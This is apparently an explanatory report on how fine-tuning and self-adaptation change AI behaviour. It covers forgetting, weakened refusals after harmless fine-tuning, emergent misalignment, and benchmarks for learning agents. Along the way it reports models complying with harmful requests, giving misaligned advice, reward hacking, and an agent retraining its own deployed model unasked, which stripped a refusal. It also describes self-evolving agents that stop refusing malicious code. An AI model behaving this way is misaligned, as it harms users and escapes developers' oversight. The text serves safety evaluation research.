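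A simulated arm that had already learned the last two of four jobs was trained further to do all four in order. With ordinary fine-tuning, it did about as badly as an arm that started from random weights. Kickstarting failed completely, because it also trained the arm to keep its poor behaviour on the first two jobs, which the arm had never learned. With behavioural cloning, the arm finished all four jobs in 80% of attempts.

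The delivery robot could lose a skill in the same way. If it has to relearn how to cross a polished lobby, it won't reach the loading ramp for a while, and its record will show no failures on the ramp because it made no deliveries there. An evaluator should therefore start the robot on the ramp. Wołczyk and colleagues similarly started 200 test games at the point where AutoAscend had first entered a deep level.

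### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken these refusals too. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 rated how harmful their answers were. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, also weakened refusals, but less.

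Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138, meaning that the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table covers seven of the models, each trained three times on each dataset with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

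| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | median 22 points |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | median 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | median 15 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 of 21 | 23 to 35 points in one model, a few at most in the others |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 | a few points at most |

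One of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, initially refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with a plan, but after 1,600 GSM8K examples it still refused. However, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the same model's safety, so mathematics data can't be assumed to be safe in general. Different training settings might explain the disagreement. In Cao and colleagues' tests, training all the weights did more damage than LoRA, producing models that complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

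Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training. To see what was lost, Cao and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They fitted the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last position before the answer, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusal had weakened, and to 87% in the others.

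So the models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but they refused less often. A probe shows what information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Still, the result is a reason not to test safeguards with a quiz, since a fine-tuned model might label every harmful request correctly and then comply with it.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Further training can also make a model give harmful answers when users haven't asked for anything harmful. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on programming answers that contained security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples such as advice that users electrocute themselves and arguments for wiping out humanity. This is called emergent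 misalignment, where "misaligned" means contrary to the values that developers tried to train into the model.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the control experiment that made the finding convincing. When Betley and colleagues trained the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause. Without that framing, the size of the effect depended heavily on the questions. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

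Training on other data has the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

One explanation is that the model treats bad examples as evidence about the kind of author who would write them, and then writes like that author on every subject. This fits the security-course result, because a teacher who shows flawed code has different intentions from a programmer who slips it into a customer's software. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests the idea on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, by looking for a few directions in its internal activity that encode such a persona and existed before the fine-tuning. Removing these directions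 throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

If the tendency is already there, an evaluator may be able to guess where it will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the same test questions before fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong case where a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

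### Measuring the spread

Domingues and colleagues wanted a measurement that separates emergent misalignment from everything else that fine-tuning changes. Their benchmark, EMERGE, has 3,202 test items for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. Two language models judge the answers. If r is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ the share afterwards, the score is

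shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now misaligned. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, the shift is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. The same increase in toxic answers, from 2% to 22%, gives a shift of only 0.20 / 0.98 = 0.20. Deception starts high in these models, at 46% to 70%, so its large shifts reflect smaller raw changes.

Across eight open models, each trained on 13 datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The figure for Ministral may be too high, because that model also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, and a less able model gives more wrong answers even if its alignment is unchanged. The figure for Qwen3.8-27B may be low because LoRA adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, which may have limited the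 training's effect.

The flawed-code dataset shows why a short test isn't enough. Averaged over the eight models trained on it, the rate of misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' short test of eight questions was 0.00, yet the shift in discrimination was 0.18. After training on bad mathematics, the rate was also 0.00, but the shift in deception was 0.31. Scores on the short test correlated well (0.84) with the average shift, but among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

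### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Some ways of training disturb old behaviour less than others. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on its own answers and a program marks them right or wrong. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods could teach the new tasks, but supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on older tasks, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them.

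The amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the new policy's choices have moved from the old one's. In a single situation it is

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ old(a) × log(old(a) / new(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions a, old(a) and new(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action, and the logarithm is the natural one. Shenfeld and colleagues average this over situations from the new task.

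Suppose the delivery robot comes to a fork where both corridors lead to the lift. Before an update, it went left 90% of the time and right 10%. Afterwards, it goes left 60% of the time and right 40%.

KL = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226

If the probabilities had stayed the same, the answer would be 0. Swapping the old and new policies gives 0.311, so their order matters.

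In a small image-recognition experiment, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while the distance the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence accounted for 71%. The researchers also constructed labels that let supervised fine-tuning solve the image task with the smallest possible KL divergence, and the network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the KL divergence rather than on the training method itself.

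Reinforcement learning stays close to the original model because it works on answers that the model already gives. In the image task, any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. If the network already tended to answer "4" or "8", reinforcement learning strengthened those answers, while the supervised labels might require "2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the perfect policy closest to the original model. Their proof uses the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. In the image task, this version predicted forgetting almost as well as the unswapped one, at 93%.

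Even if reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, it can still cause a lot. The NetHack agent, which was trained this way, lost its skills on the deeper levels.

### Is a small distance evidence of safety?

The KL divergence would be a poor safety check, even though a developer can calculate it without any data from old tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, common sense, programming, following instructions and avoiding popular misconceptions. None of those tests measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The average also covers only situations from the new task, so if the task is answering chemistry questions, it may include no request the model should refuse. Similarly, kickstarting kept the NetHack agent close to its old policy in the situations it encountered, but the agent's skill at Sokoban still suffered.

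Even in the right situation, the formula can give a small number for a dangerous change. Suppose the robot used to brake 99.99% of the time when a person stepped out in front of it, and drive on 0.01% of the time. After an update, it brakes 99% of the time and drives on 1%.

KL = 0.9999 × log(0.9999/0.99) + 0.0001 × log(0.0001/0.01) = 0.0099 − 0.0005 ≈ 0.0095

The robot now chooses to drive on 100 times as often as before, but the divergence is only about 1/24 of the divergence at the fork, where the change did no harm. The formula weights each action by how often the *old* policy chose it, so the divergence barely increases when a once-rare action becomes more common, as happens in many safety failures.

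Like elastic weight consolidation, staying close to the old policy can preserve a bad habit such as bumper braking. Emergent misalignment can still occur with reinforcement learning. Domingues and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which reinforcement learning caused it, including cases where the model had learned reward hacking.

The measurement would be more useful if an evaluator calculated it on harmful requests, or on emergencies such as the person in the corridor, and listed the largest individual values instead of the average. Large values would show where to test first, but the evaluator would still need to check the rare actions directly where values are small.

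### Retraining that nobody ordered

In all these experiments, somebody has decided to train the model and knows that it has changed. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular, describes a case where neither was true. In a simulated workplace, one downloadable model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language, and at first it got none of the test queries right. The agent's instructions were to fix the wrong outputs, with no mention of training.

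In some runs the agent decided that the model was at fault, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. That changed the application and every later copy of the agent. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it without any hint, although they completed the whole process less reliably.

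Irregular also showed that such retraining could remove a learned refusal and store sensitive information in the weights, and that the model later reproduced this information. An operator who checked only whether the application worked would have noticed neither problem. Safety tests that run only when a developer announces an update would also miss this retraining, so they should run whenever the deployed model's weights change.

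### A test for side effects

The basic test is to ask the model the same safety questions before, during and after training, and to compare the results with those from a control run on neutral data. Suppose a firm fine-tunes its office assistant on old customer-service replies, many of which are misleading about refunds. The control run uses the same customer messages, settings and amount of training, but with honest replies. The numbers below are invented.

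| Per hundred test requests | Before | One-eighth of the way | After | After the control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in the firm's format | 40 | 65 | 90 | 91 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2 | 8 | 20 | 17 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Misaligned answers on unrelated subjects | 1 | 3 | 12 | 1 |

The assistant now answers 18 more harmful requests in every hundred than the original model did. With honest replies the rise is 15, so most of it comes from fine-tuning on this sort of data, whether the replies are honest or misleading. The remaining 3 could easily be chance. The misaligned answers on unrelated subjects appear only with the misleading replies, so the content of those replies is the likely cause. If the firm removes them, the misaligned answers will stop, but the assistant will still answer 17 harmful requests in a hundred. The control run with honest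 replies helps the firm find the cause, but the firm has to base its release decision on the comparison with the original model.

A control run is informative only if its training settings match those of the real run. EMERGE has matched controls for 12 of its 13 datasets, and fine-tuning on them produced almost no misalignment. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data considerably weakened refusals, but they measured a different behaviour and used a learning rate 20 times as high, so each update could change the weights more. If the firm used gentler settings for its control run than for the real one, it would wrongly blame the customer replies for damage caused by the settings.

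Testing during training is worthwhile because the damage can come early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found that harmful compliance had risen 9 points by step 25 and 22 points by the end of training at step 200. A developer who sees the increase at step 25 can stop and change the data or settings.

A model that has learned to write flawed code will probably also write malware on request, but this reflects the training task and doesn't show a spread to other subjects. To test for spread, Domingues and colleagues gave every test item one of 15 subject labels and left out the items that matched the training data. An evaluator should still run the matching items and report them separately, because they may be where users encounter the harm. It also helps to ask some unrelated questions in the style of the training data. Domingues and colleagues describe work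 by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that some remedies only hide emergent misalignment. After these remedies, the model passes the standard questions but misbehaves when a prompt contains a cue from its training.

The test should include harmless requests because a model can look safe by refusing everything. EMERGE counts a refusal as a good answer for four of its eight behaviours and leaves it out of the calculation for the other four, so a model that always refused would have no misaligned answers, even though it would be useless. EMERGE therefore reports the change in refusals separately. XSTest, a public set of questions, includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, combined it with a set of harmful requests when they had an AI agent retrain a model whose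 refusals had been removed. The agent could use 338 of the questions as often as it liked, and the experimenters kept another 337 for a single final test. Keeping separate questions matters whenever developers repair a model in response to test results, because otherwise they may fix only its answers to the test.

Evaluators should count incoherent answers separately. EMERGE excludes them from the misalignment rate, and the share of coherent answers from one model, Qwen3-8B, fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning. That model's misalignment rate is therefore based on fewer answers, which may not be representative.

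Finally, the evaluator has to test the exact checkpoint that users will get, because training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models that refuse at different rates. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, and the share of harmful requests that the model answered differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 combinations, training weakened refusal, by their definition, with one seed but not with another.

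## Can language-model agents keep up with a changing environment?

The firm's office assistant can also adapt without any fine-tuning. Suppose the firm cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The assistant could pick up the change in three ways:

- From its context. A colleague mentions the new period, and the assistant applies it for the rest of the conversation.
- From stored memories. The assistant saves a note about the 14 days and retrieves it when a similar request arrives.
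- From rewritten instructions. A program, often another language model, adds the new period to the text that the assistant reads before every task.

When a conversation ends, the assistant loses anything it learned only from its context but keeps its memories and instructions. These are part of its harness, which is everything around the model, including its tools and control code. Changing the harness is cheap and takes effect immediately, while retraining a large model after every session would be far too expensive. Most of the 2026 benchmarks for changing environments therefore test agents whose weights stay fixed.

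### What a test has to hold fixed

If the assistant handles more refunds correctly in December than in June, learning is only one possible reason. The December requests may be easier, or the developers may have installed a better model. The assistant may have had more attempts at each request, or found its finished work from June still in the folder. A test has to hold these factors fixed and compare the assistant with a copy that did not learn.

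Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLink-Bench*, run each agent under three conditions to separate some of these explanations.

| Condition | Files and other state from earlier tasks | Updates after each task |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | Erased | Off |
| Frozen | Kept | Off |
| Evolving | Kept | On, if the agent has a way to update itself |

The benchmark has 637 tasks in 23 streams that test the use of facts, preferences and rules, and 252 tasks in 18 streams that test skills such as programming and data analysis. Later tasks often depend on earlier ones. In one kind of stream, the agent learns a reporting rule, receives a correction to part of it, and later has to apply the corrected rule without a reminder. In the skill streams, the agent practises on a few tasks and then faces a new one that needs the same skill.

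The OpenCode harness, running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45 out of 100 on the fact-and-rule tasks under Reset, 82 under Frozen and 87 under Evolving. Without the Frozen condition, an evaluator would have attributed the whole 42-point difference between Reset and Evolving to learning, even though 36 of those points came with keeping the earlier state.

The effect of the updates is much harder to see. In tests with two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, some harnesses had no learning procedure switched on, so they should have scored about the same under Frozen and Evolving. Yet DeepSeek Harness's score on the skill tasks rose from 72.9 under Frozen to 80.6 under Evolving. Another harness, Hermes, can update its memory, but its recorded learning state never changed in these tests. Its score on the skill tasks still rose from 51.1 to 65.0 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two runs can therefore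 differ by about 8 or even 14 points without any recorded learning. Chen, Lu and colleagues did not repeat their runs, and some runs used different versions of the software.

Prime Agent and Adaptive Auto-Harness, the two harnesses that often updated themselves, gained more than 14 points in only three of 12 comparisons, and their scores fell in four. Prime Agent's 23-point gain with GPT-6.1 Terra on the fact-and-rule tasks is the best evidence of learning, because scores rose in 19 of the 20 streams. The same combination did not improve at all on the skill tasks.

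Success on a retry can also look like learning. Agents could submit each answer up to three times, with feedback after a failure, and they solved about a quarter of the tasks they retried. This shows that they can use feedback to correct their work, but not how they will do on the next task.

The main comparison in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) doesn't isolate what agents learn across tasks. The exam has 120 ladders, each with five assignments, or levels, from one job, written by more than 50 professionals. In one ladder, the agent compares a chip's old processor design with the latest version, diagnoses a fault, adapts a fix, checks security and writes a notice for customers. It must satisfy every item on a checklist to reach the next level. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best among 17 combinations of model and harness, passing 42% of the 600 levels with one submission each and 48%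 when it could revise its work once after feedback. But a second chance would help even an agent that remembered nothing from earlier tasks. The paper describes a control that would measure learning across tasks, resetting the harness before each ladder, but its main results don't include it.

With one revision allowed, Opus 5 passed the first level of 86% of the ladders and the last level of 23%. This steep fall does not show that agents forget, because a single failure ends a ladder. At each later level, Opus 5 passed between 66% and 85% of the ladders that had reached it, with no steady decline.

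### New versions of the same task

The *EvoArena* benchmark (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal the same and changes the surroundings. One part has 89 command-line tasks, each followed by three or four altered versions. In one task, the agent must publish the same web page each time, while the deployment method, folder, permissions and rules for code branches change. Another part follows 12 software projects through 50 chains of real updates. The last part has 505 questions about users whose preferences shift during long conversations.

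Eight models solved an average of 43.6% of the command-line versions, 27.9% of the software updates and 47.3% of the preference questions. They solved every version in 21.5% of the command-line chains. A single failure makes a chain incomplete, so chain scores are bound to be lower, and the gap between 43.6% and 21.5% doesn't measure the difficulty of change. If success on each version were independent, the agents would complete fewer than 2% of the chains. Instead, about half of the versions they solved were in chains they completed. The effect of change, or of chance, appears in the other chains, where an agent solved some versions but failed others with the same goal.

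The command-line agent normally keeps no memory between tasks, so it can serve as the unadapted system. Xu and colleagues gave it a memory that also records what each change replaced and why. This raised its success rate from 43.6% to 46.0% of versions and from 21.5% to 27.6% of chains. They argue that most memory systems keep only the latest state, which fails if an old rule still applies to another release or comes back when somebody reverses an update. In this test, though, part of the gain may come from having any memory at all.

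### Learning one job and losing another

The fullest comparison with an unadapted system is by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*. They used one model throughout, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and one starting harness. Three methods then adapted the harness:

- ReasoningBank saves a lesson from each task and shows the agent the most similar saved lesson when a new task arrives.
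- GEPA, the method that forgot its finance skills in Liu and colleagues' experiment, rewrites a shared set of instructions.
- Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the instructions, memory files, skill files and control code. It keeps an edit only if the edit improves results on the current kind of task.

The agents worked through blocks of 50 tasks. The only feedback they received was whether they had succeeded at each task, and nobody told them when the kind of task changed. After each block, the researchers froze the harness and tested it on separate tasks of every kind in the stream, with eight attempts at each.

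The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, from the starting harness to the end of each stream. The last two rows show averages over the four streams.

| Stream | Blocks, in order | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Questions about three databases: motor racing, a programming forum, medical records | +0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | Requests with missing details, then complete requests | +4.5 | +4.5 | +4.8 |
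| Domain | Science experiments, complete requests, racing database | +2.6 | +6.2 | +1.6 |
| Compound | Forum database, racing database, incomplete requests, complete requests | +2.8 | +5.8 | +0.8 |
| Plasticity | | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Stability | | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

Plasticity and stability have slightly different definitions here from those in the evaluation matrix. If A(t,k) is the success rate on task group k after t tasks, and B(k) is the unadapted system's success rate, then

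plasticity = A(end of group k's own block, k) − B(k)

forgetting = A(end of group k's own block, k) − A(end of stream, k), or 0 if this is negative

interference = the average drop below B(k) in tests before group k's block begins

stability = −(interference + forgetting)

The researchers average each measure over the task groups. Plasticity is the gain over the system that never adapted, so it includes help or harm from earlier blocks. Stability counts only losses, so it can't be above zero. On the racing database in the topic stream, for example, the unadapted system answered 52.5% of the questions correctly. GEPA raised this to 60.0% during the racing block, but it fell to 50.5% after the other two databases. Plasticity was therefore 7.5 points and forgetting 9.5, which left the agent 2 points below the unadapted system.

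Adaptation helped in 10 of the 12 cases in the table, but the average gains were only 1.4 to 3.7 points on a starting success rate of 62.0%. Differences of a point or two are probably noise, since the unadapted system's score on complete requests ranged from 77.1% to 79.2% across streams.

GEPA learned the most but also forgot the most, and Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that current methods trade stability for plasticity. The definitions partly explain this pattern, because a method that gains little during a block has less to forget. Meta-Harness looked stable in the topic and workflow streams largely because its check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without the check, its stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 in the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 in the workflow stream.

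After the two database blocks in the compound stream, GEPA and Meta-Harness had both written general instructions to explore the available data and test everything. The agents then followed these instructions on incomplete requests, where they should have asked the user for the missing details. Before they had practised on any such requests, their success rates on them were 6.8 and 4.8 points below the unadapted system's.

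GEPA also lost old instructions when it made room for new ones. During the block of incomplete requests, it condensed seven sections about databases, 3,386 characters long, into one section of 1,034. By the end of the stream, it had lost its 4-point gain on the racing database. In the domain stream, it happened to keep the old sections word for word as it added new ones, and it forgot nothing. Mixing the tasks from the start didn't solve the problem. GEPA's final gain on the compound tasks fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the tasks still had to share space in one set of instructions.

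The worst losses came when two jobs looked alike but needed opposite behaviour. In the workflow stream, the agent first learned with GEPA to ask users for missing details, and did so on 29.8% of incomplete requests. The next requests were complete, so unnecessary questions counted as mistakes. GEPA rewrote the instructions to favour immediate action, and the agent then asked for missing details on only 11.2% of incomplete requests. Its gain on incomplete requests shrank from 15.5 points to 2.5, while its success on complete requests ended 6.5 points above the starting level.

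Separate memories didn't prevent this either. ReasoningBank searches by similarity, and an incomplete request is worded as much like a complete one as like another incomplete one. By the end of the stream, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong job for 52% of the incomplete requests, and its gain on incomplete requests had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5. A stricter similarity threshold couldn't have separated the two jobs, because the search would need to detect whether a detail was missing.

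### Which changes need new weights?

An agent whose weights never change can adapt only through what it or its developers can put into words or code. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares eight ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B. Some, including GEPA and ACE, change only text. ACE edits a list of advice called a playbook. Others, including SDFT and GRPO, change the model's weights. SDFT fine-tunes the model while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

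| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Only SDFT finished at or above the base model on all three; GEPA and ACE lost most of what they had gained in finance |
| Changed facts | Monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged unchanged ones; GRPO learned some without this damage |
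| A slow, noisy trend | Whether a share price will rise after a company's annual report, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT improved on later years; GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse |
| Effects of the agent's own actions | Chains of up to ten steps in an email program | Both ACE and fine-tuning beat the model without learning |

Harrington and colleagues conclude that updating the prompt is not enough for most kinds of environmental change. Their evidence is strongest for the noisy trend. GEPA filled its instructions with general advice about financial analysis, which did not help with later years. SDFT's accuracy on later years rose from near 50% to about 62%, but this rise is uncertain because the average covers fewer years as training moves forward.

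None of the eight methods compared lets the agent look up changed facts in an external source, though that is the obvious alternative. The firm's assistant doesn't need new weights to learn who the office manager is if it can read the staff list.

How much an agent forgets when it learns new subjects depends on how the method organises its text. Liu and colleagues used the same three subjects and the same model, but kept several sets of instructions instead of one. Before accepting a revision, their method, EFRE, tests the revised set on old examples that the set used to handle. If the revision fails, EFRE tries the other sets and creates a new one if none fits. After the biology stage, the finance score fell by 1.56 points with EFRE, compared with 25.10 with GEPA. EFRE's final average was 7.5 points higher than GRPO's. So GEPA's forgetting came at least partly from using a single prompt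 and not testing old skills, rather than from leaving the weights unchanged.

In the email program, both kinds of learning worked. An ACE playbook raised the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, from 32.4% to 46.5% on three-step chains. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 0% to 40.0%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the models and sources of experience differ. Success on ten-step chains was close to zero in every case.

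### When the rule changes in the middle of a task

An agent may also face a change while it is working. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) contains 256 simulated decision jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. For example, the agent might have to choose one of four responses, from mild to strong, to each of a series of security alerts. A hidden rule determines the best response from some of the figures in the alert, and the agent can discover the rule by testing alerts it designs itself. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. One figure stops mattering, a new one takes its place, and another starts to count in the opposite direction.

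On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models with 67.3, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.9. When the rule stayed the same throughout, scores rose by only 6.2 points on average, so agents also had trouble learning the original rule. Six of the models had learned enough for the change to lower their scores, which fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it. In the last two batches, their scores were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their level before the change.

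Wang and colleagues also asked the agents to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes overall and in 65.6% of GPT-6 Luna's. These percentages don't measure how often agents repeated an outdated decision, because an agent that had never discovered the figures involved in the change could give the same incomplete description twice. The fall in scores is better evidence that agents kept acting on old beliefs. Agents also noticed more often that a new figure mattered than that a familiar one had reversed. In 17.7% of episodes they identified only the replacement, and in 4.1% only the reversal.

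Making agents explore more by requiring a minimum number of trial cases lowered scores by 2.0 points on average. Letting the agents keep a record of their past decisions and results raised scores by 9.4 points on average, but Qwen3.8-27B got worse. It explored much less and hardly ever rechecked old findings, so the record may have misled it after the rule changed.

In these jobs, the agent's results get worse when it follows the old rule, which gives it a reason to look for a change. A new limit on what the agent is allowed to do may not make its results worse if it follows the old rule, as with the delivery robot's lower speed limit near the lifts. Suppose the office assistant reads in the morning that it may pay refunds of up to £500 without approval, and starts on a long queue of requests. An hour later, the manager lowers the limit to £200.

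To test this, an evaluator could change the limit after the assistant has read it and before it makes a payment. In some runs the assistant would receive a message about the change, and in others only the policy page would change. The evaluator would count payments above £200 in both sets of runs and in a third set where the limit was £200 from the start. If the assistant breaks the limit only when it changes midway, it is following the outdated limit. If it also breaks the limit in the third set, it fails to follow the limit even when nothing has changed.

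### What a task score leaves out

None of these six studies reports safety violations as a separate result. Some of their measures come close.

| Study | Main score | Closest thing to a safety measure |
|---|---|---|
| AdaExploreBench | Quality of decisions | Worse choices lose more points |
| EvoArena | Tasks and chains solved | How often new code breaks old functions |
| EvoLink-Bench | Average task reward | Whether work follows standing rules and preferences, as part of the task score |
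| Continual Learning Exam | Levels passed | Constraints among the checklist items |
| Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners? | Success compared with the unadapted system | How often the agent asks for missing details |
| When Does Continual Learning Require Learning | Accuracy on old and new material | Damage to facts that have not changed |

If a checklist includes a safety rule, an agent that breaks the rule fails the level. But that failure counts the same as leaving a column out of a spreadsheet, so a rise in the score from 42% to 48% doesn't show whether dangerous mistakes became rarer. Breaking a rule that no checklist includes doesn't affect the score. For example, if no checklist forbids searching a colleague's private mailbox, an agent can find a customer's bank details there, complete the refund and pass.

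The scores also leave out any harm an agent causes while learning. In AdaExploreBench, trial cases have no consequences, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried an average of 113 per episode. An agent that learned this way in a real hospital could be experimenting on patients, and its score would have to include the results.

Evaluators could add such counts to the existing task streams. In Chen, Huang and colleagues' workflow stream, for instance, some incomplete requests could ask for a payment without giving the account number. The evaluator would count payments to guessed accounts before the stream begins and after each block. GEPA's agent asked for missing details less often after practising on complete requests, so this count might well rise in the same block as its score on complete requests.

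## Do agents that learn from their own experience become less safe?

As an agent learns to do its job better, it may also become more harmful. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for this combination in self-evolving agents, which are language-model agents that change their own weights, memory, tools or workflow from experience. They call unsafe drift in such agents misevolution, and they describe all four kinds of change with one update rule:

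θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow as it starts task i. The record of what it did on the task is τᵢ, and rᵢ is the feedback it received. The function f turns these into the next version of the agent. It might retrain the model, save a lesson, store a new program as a tool, or rearrange the steps that the agent follows. Designers choose f to maximise

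Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ)

where the utility u usually measures performance on the tasks. The sum has no separate term for cost, so an update that raises the score and weakens a safeguard counts as an improvement.

Three of the experiments used the same safety test, RedCode-Gen, which consists of 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. The agents had practised only on ordinary programming.

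| What changed | Model | Programming score | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 19.9% → 31.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% |

All three agents got better at programming and refused much less often. The memory result is the most worrying because that model refused almost everything at first, while the other two already complied with most of the requests.

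### Agents that retrain themselves

The first row covers Absolute Zero, a training method in which a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. On about 21,000 harmful questions, the share of safe answers fell by 6 to 9 percentage points in every model. They also trained two of the models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps on 400 harmful requests. Safety declined gradually, so an evaluator who tested only the first few updates could have missed most of the decline.

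The model invented its own training problems and none contained anything harmful, so this is another case of the fine-tuning side effects described earlier. Reinforcement learning lowered the 7B coding model's share of safe answers from 70.5% to 63.5%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same correct solutions caused a larger drop, to 52.25%, as Shenfeld and colleagues' work would predict.

A second agent, SEAgent, operates a computer by looking at the screen and retrains itself on increasingly difficult tasks. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% after this training. Before the training, it refused to put a horrifying picture into a video to startle viewers, but afterwards it started the task. Its success on harmless tasks in one code editor also rose, from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that can finish more tasks will finish more harmful ones even if it is no more willing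 to try. Shao and colleagues measured unsafe intentions separately and found that these also increased in most categories, so greater skill probably explains only part of the rise in completed unsafe actions.

### Notes about good work can weaken refusals

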